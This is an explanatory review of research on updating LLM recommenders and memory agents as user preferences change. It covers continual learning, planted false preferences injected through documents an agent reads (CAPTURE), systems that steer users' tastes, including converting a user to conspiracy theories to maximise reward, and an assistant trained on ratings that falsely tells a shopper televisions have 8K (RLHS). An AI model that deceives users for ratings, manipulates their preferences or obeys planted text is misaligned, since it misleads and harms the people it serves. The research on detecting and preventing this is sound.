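*An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of updating a 7-billion-parameter recommender on Amazon purchases of beauty products and toys. It called people "active" if they bought something after a chosen cut-off date, as 707 of the 15,139 beauty shoppers and 602 of the 11,822 toy shoppers did. The model had to pick each person's next purchase from 30 products, and the table shows how often it was right.

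| Update | Beauty, active | Beauty, everyone | Toys, active | Toys, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 36.1% | 33.9% | 32.1% |
| Retraining on all data | 43.8% | 37.2% | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuning on new data | 44.1% | 35.6% | 33.4% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty (EWC) | 43.7% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 32.6% |
| Locate-Forget-Update | 46.0% | 37.8% | 38.7% | 33.6% |

Retraining from scratch on old and new data together helped everyone. These results don't show that it overwrites people's lasting tastes, as *RAIE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues it can. The main problem is how long it takes. Retraining on the toy data took over two hours, compared with 6.4 minutes for fine-tuning, and a large service has thousands of times as many users.

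Fine-tuning on the new data alone takes little compute but worsens predictions for shoppers who aren't in that data. Assuming one test purchase per shopper, fine-tuning on beauty products gained about 10 correct predictions among active shoppers, who appear in the new data, and lost about 83 among the rest. Both groups share the same model weights, and the training loss doesn't rise when predictions for the absent shoppers get worse. On toys, predictions got slightly worse even for the active shoppers.

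### Protecting weights and replaying data

Most of these updates use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W_0 and adds a small trainable module, called an adapter:

W = W_0 + BA

A W_0 with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain only 65,536. The model can still forget when W_0 is frozen, because its predictions depend on the sum of W_0 and BA.

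One classic remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), where they compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value. The loss is

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data, θ*_i is the old value of weight *i*, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. F_i is the weight's importance, which *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) estimates by averaging the squared gradients of the log-likelihood over a sample of the training data. If one weight has an importance of 4 and another 0.01, moving the first adds 400 times as much to the penalty as moving the second by the same amount.

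The simplest version stores a copy of the old weights and their importances for every earlier task. For the 40 million weights that Liu and colleagues train, it would store nearly a billion numbers after twelve updates. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) describes a smaller version that keeps only the latest weights and a running estimate of their importance, which would be about 80 million numbers here.

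A more serious drawback is that the model learns less. In the toy test, EWC prevented the overall decline but left active shoppers slightly worse off than with no update. The weights that store one person's stable tastes may also have to change for somebody else.

The other classic remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier periods into the new training data. Replay needs extra storage and computation, and the service has to keep users' old data. Some of that data also misleads a recommender because the user's tastes have changed. If a listener no longer likes indie rock, replaying last year's sessions trains the model to recommend it again.

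Yoo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems*, question how much a recommender should retain. It needs to keep old tastes only if they still help to predict what people want now, because it doesn't need to predict what they wanted last year. An image classifier, by contrast, should still recognise cats after it learns about lorries.

A common design freezes each period's adapter and adds a new one on top. In a test on Amazon purchases of musical instruments, its NDCG@5 was 27% lower than that of a single adapter that was continually updated. The gap was only 8% when each period contained different people. Freezing adapters therefore appears to do the most harm when the same people return with different tastes.

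Yoo and colleagues instead keep one adapter and penalise its distance from its previous version. In a simplified mathematical model, each direction of change in the weights ends up at

[s/(s + λ)] · (best fit to the new data) + [λ/(s + λ)] · (old value)

where *s* measures how strongly the new data bear on that direction. With λ at 1, the adapter moves 90% of the way to the new optimum if *s* is 9, but only 9% of the way if *s* is 0.1. A well-documented move towards bossa nova would go through almost completely, while a taste for Christmas music would survive an update in June.

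### Changing only part of the model

RAIE tries to limit each update to one kind of taste:

1. A program cuts every user's history into short, overlapping stretches, and a language model turns each stretch into an embedding.
2. The program groups these embeddings into *K* clusters, called regions. Each region has a centre, a radius and its own LoRA adapter.
3. When new behaviour arrives, the program measures its similarity, s_k, to each region's centre and converts the similarities into confidences, p_k = e^s_k / Σ_j e^s_j.
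4. It edits the regions according to the rules below, then trains each region's adapter on that region's old and new data.
5. To make a recommendation, it finds the region closest to the user's recent behaviour and switches on that adapter.

| Highest confidence | Edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High, well ahead of the next region | Update | Moves the centre and adjusts the radius |
| High, but close to the next region | Expand | Moves the centre and can widen the boundary, up to a limit |
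| Low | Add | Saves the stretch, then forms new regions once enough have accumulated |

If the dinner listener's bossa nova falls into a region of quiet acoustic music, training on it doesn't change the adapter for loud rock. But the regions are very broad. RAIE worked best with three regions for films and five for Yelp reviews. All users share these regions, so an update prompted by some people's new tastes still affects many others.

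The rule for adding regions also has a flaw, because confidence can be equally low when behaviour resembles several regions and when it resembles none. The formula uses only the differences between similarities, so similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 give a highest confidence of 36%, and so do similarities of 0.1, 0 and 0.

Zeng and colleagues split MovieLens film ratings and Yelp reviews by date, using the earliest half for initial training, the next 30% for the update and the last 20% for testing. The table shows how often the right item appeared in the top ten recommendations from OpenP5, a language-model recommender.

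| Update | Films, old data | Films, future | Yelp, old data | Yelp, future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.90% | 3.56% | 1.23% | 0.51% |
| One LoRA adapter | 11.09% | 8.77% | 0.71% | 0.68% |
| One adapter with replay | 26.75% | 8.87% | 1.05% | 0.79% |
| RAIE | 27.68% | 9.35% | 1.25% | 0.85% |

Ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled accuracy on future films but cut accuracy on the old data by more than half. Replay, which includes old data in the training, reversed this forgetting without reducing accuracy on future films. RAIE did slightly better than replay, which is the fairest comparison because both methods train on old data. RAIE helped more with BERT4Rec, an older recommender that isn't based on a large language model. There it found 8.7% of future films, compared with 5.7% for the next best method.

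Locate-Forget-Update limits changes to certain layers of the model instead:

1. *Locate.* For each active user, the model processes the history up to the cut-off date, then the full history. A program finds the layer whose internal state differs most between the two. The 30% of layers that it picks most often are the ones to train.
2. *Forget.* A small conventional recommender scores how well each old purchase fits the user's current tastes, and the program removes the worst few from the training data. This step doesn't erase anything from the language model.
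3. *Update.* Training changes only the adapters in the chosen layers. Its loss rewards correct predictions for active users and adds a KL penalty if predictions for inactive users move away from those of the old model.

The method performed best in Liu and colleagues' comparison and took 7.9 minutes on the toy data. Over three successive updates, it kept improving for active shoppers without losing accuracy overall, while plain fine-tuning declined steeply.

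The choice of layers matters for active shoppers. Their accuracy fell from 46.0% to 43.9% on beauty products and from 38.7% to 34.5% on toys when the layers were chosen at random. Leaving out the filter lowered accuracy by less, 0.9 points on beauty products and 1.5 on toys. The test didn't include other shoppers, so it doesn't show that choosing the layers deliberately protects accuracy for them.

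The results for inactive shoppers are surprisingly good. On beauty products, the figures imply that accuracy for them rose by about 1.6 points, although the penalty only trains the model to keep its old predictions for them. The model may have learned something general from the active shoppers. The formula sums the penalty over every inactive user, but it was presumably applied to only a small sample, because one pass through the data took 2.9 minutes. This was less than plain fine-tuning on active shoppers alone, while one pass of full retraining took over an hour.

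### Repeated rounds of preference training

Services such as Spotify may also apply DPO again and again, and each round can undo earlier ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on six sets of preferences in sequence, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. LifeAlign replays some earlier pairs and changes the DPO loss to

L = −(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r)

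Here *r* is DPO's margin, the preferred output's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The extra factor reduces training on pairs the model already gets right. The table compares how strongly each loss affects the margin.

| Margin | DPO | LifeAlign |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong order) | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 (right order) | 0.12 | 0.005 |

A pair with a margin of zero gets only 60% of the push it would get from DPO, although according to the paper the two losses are nearly identical for new pairs. The method also depends on keeping the original model as the reference. If a service made each new model the reference for the next round, the margin of every old pair would reset to zero, and the method would treat those pairs as unlearned.

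After each round of training, LifeAlign also discards the smallest components of the adapter's changes as noise, then halves whatever remains along the directions of earlier updates. If earlier training moved the weights east and the new round moves them 3 units east and 4 north, the model keeps 1.5 east and 4 north. A move of 3 units west would also shrink to 1.5, so the method weakens an intended reversal of earlier training as much as an accidental one.

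A language model scored the answers out of 100. The middle column gives the average change in score on earlier tasks from the end of each task's own round to the end of all six rounds.

| Method | Change on earlier tasks | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| Training in sequence, no protection | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| EWC | −11.8 | 46.2 |
| Replay | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All six sets at once | – | 57.0 |

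Editing the adapter contributed more than the new loss. Replay with only the editing gave a final average of 55.6, compared with 51.8 for replay with only the new loss. With another model, Mistral, scores on earlier tasks fell by 1.7 points instead of rising. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn several kinds of preference in turn, but it didn't include people who changed their minds, for whom some forgetting would be desirable.

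### Which reactions are worth learning from?

Preserving a model's old knowledge doesn't help much if its new training examples are wrong. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small Qwen3 models (0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) learn from simulated users. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Each night, Kongsilp trained a LoRA adapter on the accepted attempts and a replay of recent ones. If the judge rejected an attempt but accepted a retry, the two also became a DPO pair. Kongsilp did 127 of these runs, called "lives", some lasting a year.

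Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, the simulated online shop. The main comparison was among three kinds of judge: one that knew the true outcome, the learning model itself, and a separate, frozen model that read the user's reaction. Scores are out of 100 and come from shopping tasks that the model never trained on.

| Judge | Simulated users | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Plain-spoken | 14.2 | – |
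| True outcome | Plain-spoken | 63.2 | 61 after a year (one life) |
| The model itself | Plain-spoken | 27.0 | – |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Plain-spoken | 23.1 | 5 after a year (separate lives) |
| Separate reader, version 1 | Plain-spoken | 39.7 | – |
| Separate reader, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 | – |
| Separate reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 | 14.7 after 60 days |

When models judged themselves, they improved for about a week, then lost most of the gain. Changing the adapter didn't prevent this, even in two designs that froze older adapters.

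Version 2 of the reader failed because realistic users are polite even when the model fails. In one case, the model bought nothing and the shopper replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this reply its top score, so the model was trained on a failure as if it were a success. Three of the five lives learned from such replies on the first night and had collapsed by the next day.

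Across 97 lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14 (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is a cleaner test, since all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or below. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

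Version 3 first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs performed nearly as well as the true-outcome judge for two weeks, then got worse, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the true-outcome judge.

Kongsilp does not establish what caused the fading. DPO may have contributed, because each night's training used that morning's model as the reference. A pair that the model had learned weeks earlier would start again with a margin of zero, and DPO would train on it as strongly as it had the first time. The true-outcome lives had no such pairs. Running the version 3 lives without DPO would test this, as would limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

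The skill these models gained and lost was also very basic. Before training, they bought something on 19% of test tasks, and after two weeks with the true-outcome judge they did so on 99%. The products they bought matched the requests no better than before. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning to finish a purchase than about learning someone's taste.

A second set of tasks, τ²-bench, involved customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The customers couldn't see whether the agent had made the right changes in the database, and they often thanked it when it hadn't. Version 3 recognised their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Something similar could happen to a shopping agent if a customer thanks it for a lens before finding out it doesn't fit the camera.

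Even using true outcomes didn't stop the larger model from getting worse at some tasks there. About three-quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, where the models succeeded most often. The larger model improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks, but fell from 11% to 6% on retail and from 32% to 10% on telecoms, which it never practised. Each condition had only three lives and the tests were small, so only the telecoms drop is clearly larger than noise.

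### An agent that adjusts a live recommender

A live service can measure some true outcomes with A/B tests, though usually for groups of users and not for single recommendations. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that uses such measurements to adjust two recommenders on large social platforms. The agent learns by reading a record of its own earlier decisions and their effects, without changing any model's weights.

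On a video service, CORAL may change how many candidates each retrieval source contributes, within fixed limits. On the other service, it chooses how much computing power to spend on each group of users, from a fixed menu. It can't rewrite the retrieval or ranking logic. In each cycle *t* it looks for settings *s* that

maximise J_t(s) subject to c_t(s) ≤ B

J_t is engagement, c_t is the operating cost and B is the budget. The operator can also reverse the problem by minimising cost at a given level of engagement. The best settings change with content and behaviour, so the agent has to keep searching.

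Every three days, the agent reviews current statistics and its last three cycles, estimates the effect of its previous change, and proposes new settings with reasons. A conventional optimiser then adjusts any proposal that would exceed the budget, and the system applies the result.

The agent compares figures from before and after each change. This comparison is weak evidence, particularly over three days, because it may compare a weekend with weekdays. The agent also uses A/B test results when it has them. These tests, which involved millions of users, provide much stronger evidence.

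On the video service, the agent's first proposal slightly raised watch time but not the number of viewing sessions. Its second was too aggressive and had no significant effect. After several more cycles, sessions rose by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% at no extra serving cost. Using separate settings for different user groups raised sessions by 0.23% among new users with little history.

On the other service, the first round saved millions of dollars a year in computing costs. The second increased those savings by 44% by extending the same change to more groups, with no statistically significant change in engagement. Azhar and colleagues conclude that the agent's decisions improve as the loop repeats, but two or three rounds per service are weak evidence, especially as one round made no progress and another mostly extended an earlier change. Azhar and colleagues also don't compare the agent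 with an ordinary optimiser given the same controls, so the benefit of using a language model is unclear.

People still supervise the loop, although Azhar and colleagues expect automatic limits to take over more of this work. The agent's memory is deliberately short because older results may no longer apply. A failed change drops out of memory after nine days, and the agent could then try it again.

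## How can the system tell a changed preference from a passing mood, tampering or its own influence?

Whether the system writes notes or updates weights, it starts by observing that somebody has behaved differently. Suppose the dinner listener has played loud indie rock for years, then plays only quiet acoustic music for a week. At least four things could explain this, and each calls for a different update.

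| Explanation | What might have happened | Suitable update |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | The listener has tired of loud music | Replace the old preference |
| Passing mood or occasion | The parents are staying for the week | Keep the old preference, and use the new one until they leave |
| Tampering | Somebody put a false note about the listener's tastes in a document the agent read, and the agent acted on it | Reject the note and restore the old preference |
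| The system's own influence | The service pushed quiet music because people leave it on for longer | Depends on whether the listener before or after the change should decide |

A service can also cause a lasting change in what a user prefers, so a changed preference and the system's own influence can both explain the same behaviour. The listening log alone isn't enough to tell which explanations apply. PAHF mostly avoids the question by taking users' corrections at face value.

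### One contradiction proves little

People contradict themselves even when no recommender has influenced them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied 404 people who repeatedly chose which of two invented patients should get a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the case was hard. Some seemed to settle on a simpler rule over time, while others varied without a clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but that choices alone don't show which is which.

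Choosing a song is less demanding than choosing a patient, so the rates may not carry over. But an example shows how chance contradictions limit what an agent can infer. Suppose that 1% of a listener's tastes have changed since the agent last checked. If a taste is unchanged, the listener's choices contradict the agent's record 10% of the time by chance. If it has changed, they contradict the record 90% of the time. After one contradiction, the probability of a real change is only 8%. It rises to 45% after two in a row and 88% after three.

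This calculation assumes that lapses are independent. A bad mood can last all evening and produce three contradictions in an hour, so three on separate days are much better evidence of a changed preference.

### Averages that wait for a pattern

The simplest way to wait for more evidence is to average recent behaviour. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, combine two kinds of average. Their method tracks how a user likes a chatbot to reply, such as how briefly or how formally, but the arithmetic would work equally well for a taste in quiet music. If p_t is the latest reading of a preference, the averages are

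SW_t = (p_{t−W+1} + … + p_t) / W

EMA_t = β · EMA_{t−1} + (1 − β) · p_t

SW is a sliding window, the plain average of the last *W* readings. EMA is an exponential moving average, which keeps every old reading but gives it less weight at each step. With β at 0.7, each new reading has a weight of 0.3.

Suppose the listener's score for quiet music has long been 0.2 and jumps to 0.9. The table compares a jump that persists with one that lasts for only one reading.

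| Readings since the jump | Lasting: exponential | Lasting: 3-step window | One-off: exponential | One-off: 3-step window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The first reading after the jump moves each average by the same amount whether or not the jump lasts. After that, the window catches up with a lasting change sooner than the exponential average does, but it also lets through more noise. If the readings vary at random, the window keeps a third of their variance and the exponential average keeps about 18%. A shorter window or a heavier weight on new readings lets the agent adapt faster but makes it easier to mislead, and no setting avoids this trade-off.

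Sun and colleagues blend the two averages and treat a wide gap between them as a sign of change. With the numbers above, the gap for a lasting jump grows from 0.02 to 0.11 to 0.24, while for a one-off it peaks at 0.13. A threshold of 0.2 would tell them apart, but only at the third reading. (The published version also divides the gap by the variability of the averages.)

Adding the method to A-MEM, one of the existing memory systems it was tested with, raised the mean of two scores on questions about the timing of events from 16.1 to 22.4. Using only one of the method's averages gave 14.1 or 15.4, worse than the 19.5 from a fixed profile based on the first five turns. The questions test memory for conversations, so the results give little evidence of whether the method can tell moods from lasting changes. The method also measures the user's preferred length and density of information from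 the chatbot's own replies. If the chatbot happened to write several long replies, the method would record a growing preference for long replies.

Averaging also fails when somebody has two stable preferences for different occasions. If a listener wants a loudness of 0.9 on six days and 0.2 on Sundays, the average is 0.8, which is far too loud for Sundays. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a 9-billion-parameter model to record each belief about a user with its evidence, scope and status. A note might read "mother loves bossa nova; said on Sunday; dinners with parents; active". Its status can change to superseded if a later preference replaces it, or to retracted if the user asks the system to stop using it, which doesn't imply that it was false. In one of the paper's examples, an order for oat milk applies "to this delivery only", so it doesn't affect later orders.

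The model rewrites these notes from the original record for every new request, so an error in one set needn't carry over to the next. Lu and colleagues report that this method had the best results among the memory systems they compared on two benchmarks of changing preferences. But the notes' accuracy depends on the record's, and some of what an agent reads didn't come from the user.

### Planted preferences

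An agent reads web pages, shared documents and the output of its tools, and anyone who controls one of these can insert a false statement about what the user wants. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a memory system that tries to accept real changes in the user's preferences and reject planted ones.

An extractor, a language model with 3 billion parameters, first turns each event into six fields: the claim, its direction (for or against), its scope, its timescale, the extractor's confidence, and the source. About seven in ten events contain no information about preferences, so training also rewards the extractor for extracting nothing from them.

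A second model, the gate, then determines what to do with the claim. It keeps a running summary of the user that reflects both events and the time between them, so forty messages in one afternoon don't count the same as forty over a month. It assigns a probability to each of six actions.

| Action | When it might suit the dinner listener |
|---|---|
| Retain the old belief | "Oh good, even more piano", said sarcastically |
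| Add a new one | The listener mentions fado for the first time |
| Narrow an old one | "No rock while my parents are here" |
| Revise it | In two separate weeks, the listener says they have gone off indie rock |
| Quarantine the claim | A web page states that this listener now wants only one label's artists |
| Ask | "Quiet stuff from now on" could mean tonight or for good |

The agent asks a question when the probabilities are spread too evenly, but only about once in twelve interactions at most. A quarantined claim can't affect recommendations, and the system drops it if nothing confirms it within 14 days. Quarantine is a sensible precaution against planted text, but the system could drop a true remark about what the parents like before their next monthly visit.

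The system stores each accepted belief in one of three layers, which lose weight at different rates. Based on the fixed decay rates alone, a stable preference keeps 87% of its weight after two weeks without confirmation, one tied to a context keeps 25%, and a passing goal keeps less than 0.1%. The system overwrites a stable preference only after the user makes two confident statements in separate sessions, or three in one session.

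### What CAPTURE's theorem rules out

Many simpler defences look only at how recently something confirmed the old belief and where the new claim came from. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on every rule of this kind:

false accepts + false rejects ≥ 1 − δ

The left side is the share of planted claims that the rule accepts plus the share of genuine changes that it rejects. δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of timing and source for genuine and planted claims when the attacker imitates genuine changes as closely as possible. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

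A rule can err by rejecting genuine claims or accepting planted ones. These two error rates add up to 1 minus the difference between the share of genuine claims the rule accepts and the share of planted claims it accepts. By the definition of δ, that difference is at most δ for any rule, so the error rates add up to at least 1 − δ.

For example, suppose 80% of genuine changes come directly from the user and 20% through documents, while planted claims are split evenly between the two routes because users sometimes paste in text they have read elsewhere. The distance between the two distributions is 0.3. A system that accepts only what comes directly from the user lets in 50% of planted claims and rejects 20% of genuine changes. These two error rates add up to 70%, which equals the limit.

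The theorem does not rule out separating genuine changes from planted ones. Against any given attacker, a rule that uses the whole history can do at least as well as a filter based on the source, and it does better if the history would sometimes reverse the filter's decision. In a test on matched pairs with one attacker, the error rates of a source-based filter added up to 66%, while those of a separate classifier with the full history added up to 33%.

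Asking the user also helps if the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is smaller than the chance of error without asking. The proof assumes that the attacker can't interfere with the answer. Whether a change counts as genuine also depends partly on the user confirming it, so the proof can't show how reliable real answers are.

### How well CAPTURE works

Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,400 synthetic conversations covering stable tastes, genuine changes, harmless ambiguity such as sarcasm and typing errors, planted claims, and conflicts between a user's wishes and safety. They kept 480 conversations with 96 invented users for the final test and used a different family of language models to write those conversations. The win rate below is against the same chatbot without personalisation.

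| Memory system | Win rate | Planted preferences followed | Genuine changes followed | False updates from harmless ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours recent information | 63.8% | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Replaces whatever a new claim contradicts | 66.1% | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Trusts only the user's own messages | 61.5% | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Simpler model with CAPTURE's training labels | 69.3% | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
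| CAPTURE | 71.5% | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE follows nearly as many genuine changes as the system that favours recent information, and it is much safer. Most of its advantage over the simple rules comes from training on labelled examples, since the simpler model trained on the same labels performs nearly as well. The layers and the treatment of time account for the rest. When the right response was to limit a preference to one context, CAPTURE did so 71% of the time, compared with 4% for the system that replaces contradicted beliefs.

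The security result is weaker than the table suggests. When an attacker had a copy of the released model and could adapt to it, CAPTURE followed 24.7% of planted preferences. The filter that trusts only the user's messages followed 22.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. Twelve outsiders who had not seen the benchmark succeeded more often against CAPTURE than its designers' standard attacks (18.3%), but less often than they did against the filter (26.3%).

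The filter is weakest on text that the user pastes in from elsewhere. It followed 43.6% of the preferences planted in such text, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE. It did slightly better than CAPTURE on claims that came directly from an outside source.

In a further test, 40 people used a neutral assistant for two to three weeks. The researchers then replayed these histories to each system with planted claims added. CAPTURE followed 12% of the claims and the filter followed 15%, a difference that was again too small to tell them apart. CAPTURE's win rate was 67.5%, compared with 63.0% for the system that replaces contradicted beliefs. The test is decent evidence that CAPTURE tracks real people's preferences, but weaker evidence about its security, because CAPTURE's designers wrote the planted claims.

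CAPTURE counts a change as genuine if the user really wants something different. The gate should therefore accept the listener's new taste for quiet music even if months of recommendations created it.

### When the system changes the preferences that judge it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues take up this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write the person's state of mind as θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and let the system's action *a* change it along with the state of the world, *s*:

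T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same person can score one recommendation differently at different times. The situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under R_θ for every θ the person could reach.

In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will become a believer and want more. The first one scores −100 by his current preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories gives a total score of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximises satisfaction over three or more steps will convert him. The paper also proves, more generally, that if people can score higher on average after a change than they ever could without it, a system that plans far enough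 ahead will cause the change, because the loss happens once and the gain continues.

Most readers will think the original Bob should decide. But the same numbers fit a listener who dislikes the first bossa nova record, comes to love the style and is glad of it for life, and many people would let that listener's later self decide. Because the mathematics is identical in both cases, choosing which self to serve takes a value judgement, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making it.

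| Whose judgement counts | Case for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | It pays to turn people into ones who are easier to please |
| The person at the end | Hindsight is often wiser | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even in a single step |
| The person at the start | Winning them over later earns nothing | It can lock in old preferences, or lead people to a life they will hate |
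| The person as they would have become without the system | It allows for natural growth | It rules out improving on that growth, and some influence still pays |
| The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how their preferences develop | It forbids influence outright | In most of the examples, the system can then only do nothing |
| The person at the next step only | The system can't profit from long campaigns | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
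| One version chosen as correct, such as a fully informed self | It is right if the choice is right | Somebody must choose, and the system may still lead people away from that version |
| Every version the person could become, each of which must be no worse off than without the system | It harms none of them | They often disagree so much that only doing nothing qualifies |

Serving a person's initial preferences can lock them into a life that makes them unhappy. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will be miserable if he becomes one. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. Retraining on fresh feedback doesn't always prevent lock-in. If Bob is already a believer when the service asks what he wants, he asks for more of the same, so the new reward model matches the old one.

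According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement in effect serve the preferences a person has at each moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to serving the preferences they have at the end, and it rewards misleading claims if those raise the ratings. Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence users but creates others. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can learn that clickbait loses the user's trust.

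These invented examples prove that each answer can fail, but they don't show how often real recommenders change people's tastes. Five of the eight answers give a sensible result in some cases where others fail, so a designer who knows the setting may be able to choose a suitable one.

In Bob's case, for instance, the system leaves him alone if it serves him as he was at the start or as he would have become without it, or if it looks only one step ahead. It also leaves him alone if it is forbidden to alter his development or must leave no version of him worse off. It converts him if it serves him as he is at each moment or as he is at the end.

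*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes judging how preferences change instead of choosing one version of the person. Under its standard, changes should be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. The standard fits the bossa nova story well, but the converted Bob may also endorse his new beliefs on reflection, so the difficulty remains.

Even detecting influence requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how preferences would have developed had the system done nothing, but a music service has to show some songs. A practical substitute is to give a random group of listeners unpersonalised recommendations. If 30% of the main group move towards quiet music in six months and 20% of the random group do, personalisation accounts for a net ten listeners in every hundred.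 The comparison can't identify which listeners were influenced, so it doesn't show what the agent should do about the dinner listener. Friends in different groups may also influence each other and shrink the difference. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accounts for such social ties by modelling a whole population instead of one user.

### Influence as a design goal

Some designers want their agents to change people's tastes. In *Tunable LLM-based Proactive Recommendation Agent*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that a recommender that caters only to known interests gradually narrows them, and that people can develop new interests as they try new things. Their agent, T-PRA, leads a user towards a chosen target item through a series of intermediate recommendations.

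Three language models share the work. An Advisor studies the user's reactions and suggests a direction, and an Actor picks the next item. In one example, the user has responded well to the game *Call of Juarez*, so the Advisor suggests more open-world action games on the way to the target, *Eidolon*. During training, a Critic estimates the long-term value, V, of each situation and gives every possible recommendation an advantage:

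A(s_n, a_n) = r_n + γV(s_{n+1}) − V(s_n)

Here γ sets how much future rewards count. The recommendations with the highest and lowest advantages form a DPO pair for training the Actor, and the Advisor learns from similar pairs of suggestions. The immediate reward, r_n, combines the coherence of the sequence, progress towards the target and a simulated user's acceptance. As printed, the coherence term is the distance between consecutive items, so it would reward abrupt jumps unless its weight were negative.

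Wang and colleagues report that T-PRA raised interest in the target 38% more effectively, on average, than the best earlier methods. The target rose 433 places in the simulated user's ranking of about 6,000 games, and 1,277 places among about 14,000 books. Acceptance of the games along the way was 0.588, compared with 0.651 for the best competing method, which ran on a different language model. When both used the same model, T-PRA's acceptance was slightly higher.

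The simulated user is a program that predicts a person's next item from their previous ones. Adding games that resemble the target to its input will tend to raise its prediction for the target, even if a real player's tastes would not have changed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that T-PRA can cultivate a real person's interests.

Broadening people's tastes is still a reasonable aim, and a listener might welcome an agent that gradually introduced them to bossa nova. But T-PRA's targets in these tests were picked at random from the catalogue, regardless of whether the user had asked for them or would later be glad of them. The acceptance reward discourages recommendations that users dislike along the way, but nothing in the training checks whether the target itself is good for them. A music service could use the same method to lead the listener to their mother's favourite records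 or to an album that a label had paid it to promote.

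## When does optimising for user satisfaction make the advice worse?

An agent can serve people badly by raising their expectations, even if it doesn't change their tastes. A shopper usually rates an online assistant's advice at the end of the chat, before the parcel arrives, so the rating reflects how good the purchase sounds. Training that rewards high ratings may improve the assistant's advice, but it may also teach the assistant to make poor advice sound good.

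Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *RLHS* that the second outcome is a real danger. Their proposed remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows an evaluator the simulated outcome of the advice before they judge it.

### A television without 8K

In one test case, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. None of the shop's three televisions has it, but only the assistant can see the specifications. An assistant trained on immediate ratings tells the shopper that two of the three qualify. A shopper who believes this will probably buy one and rate the service highly, then find out at home that the picture isn't 8K.

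Liang and colleagues score what the shopper ends up with, which they call true utility:

| What the shopper does | True utility |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys a product without the required feature | −1 |
| Buys a product with the feature | Lowest price of any qualifying product, divided by the price paid |

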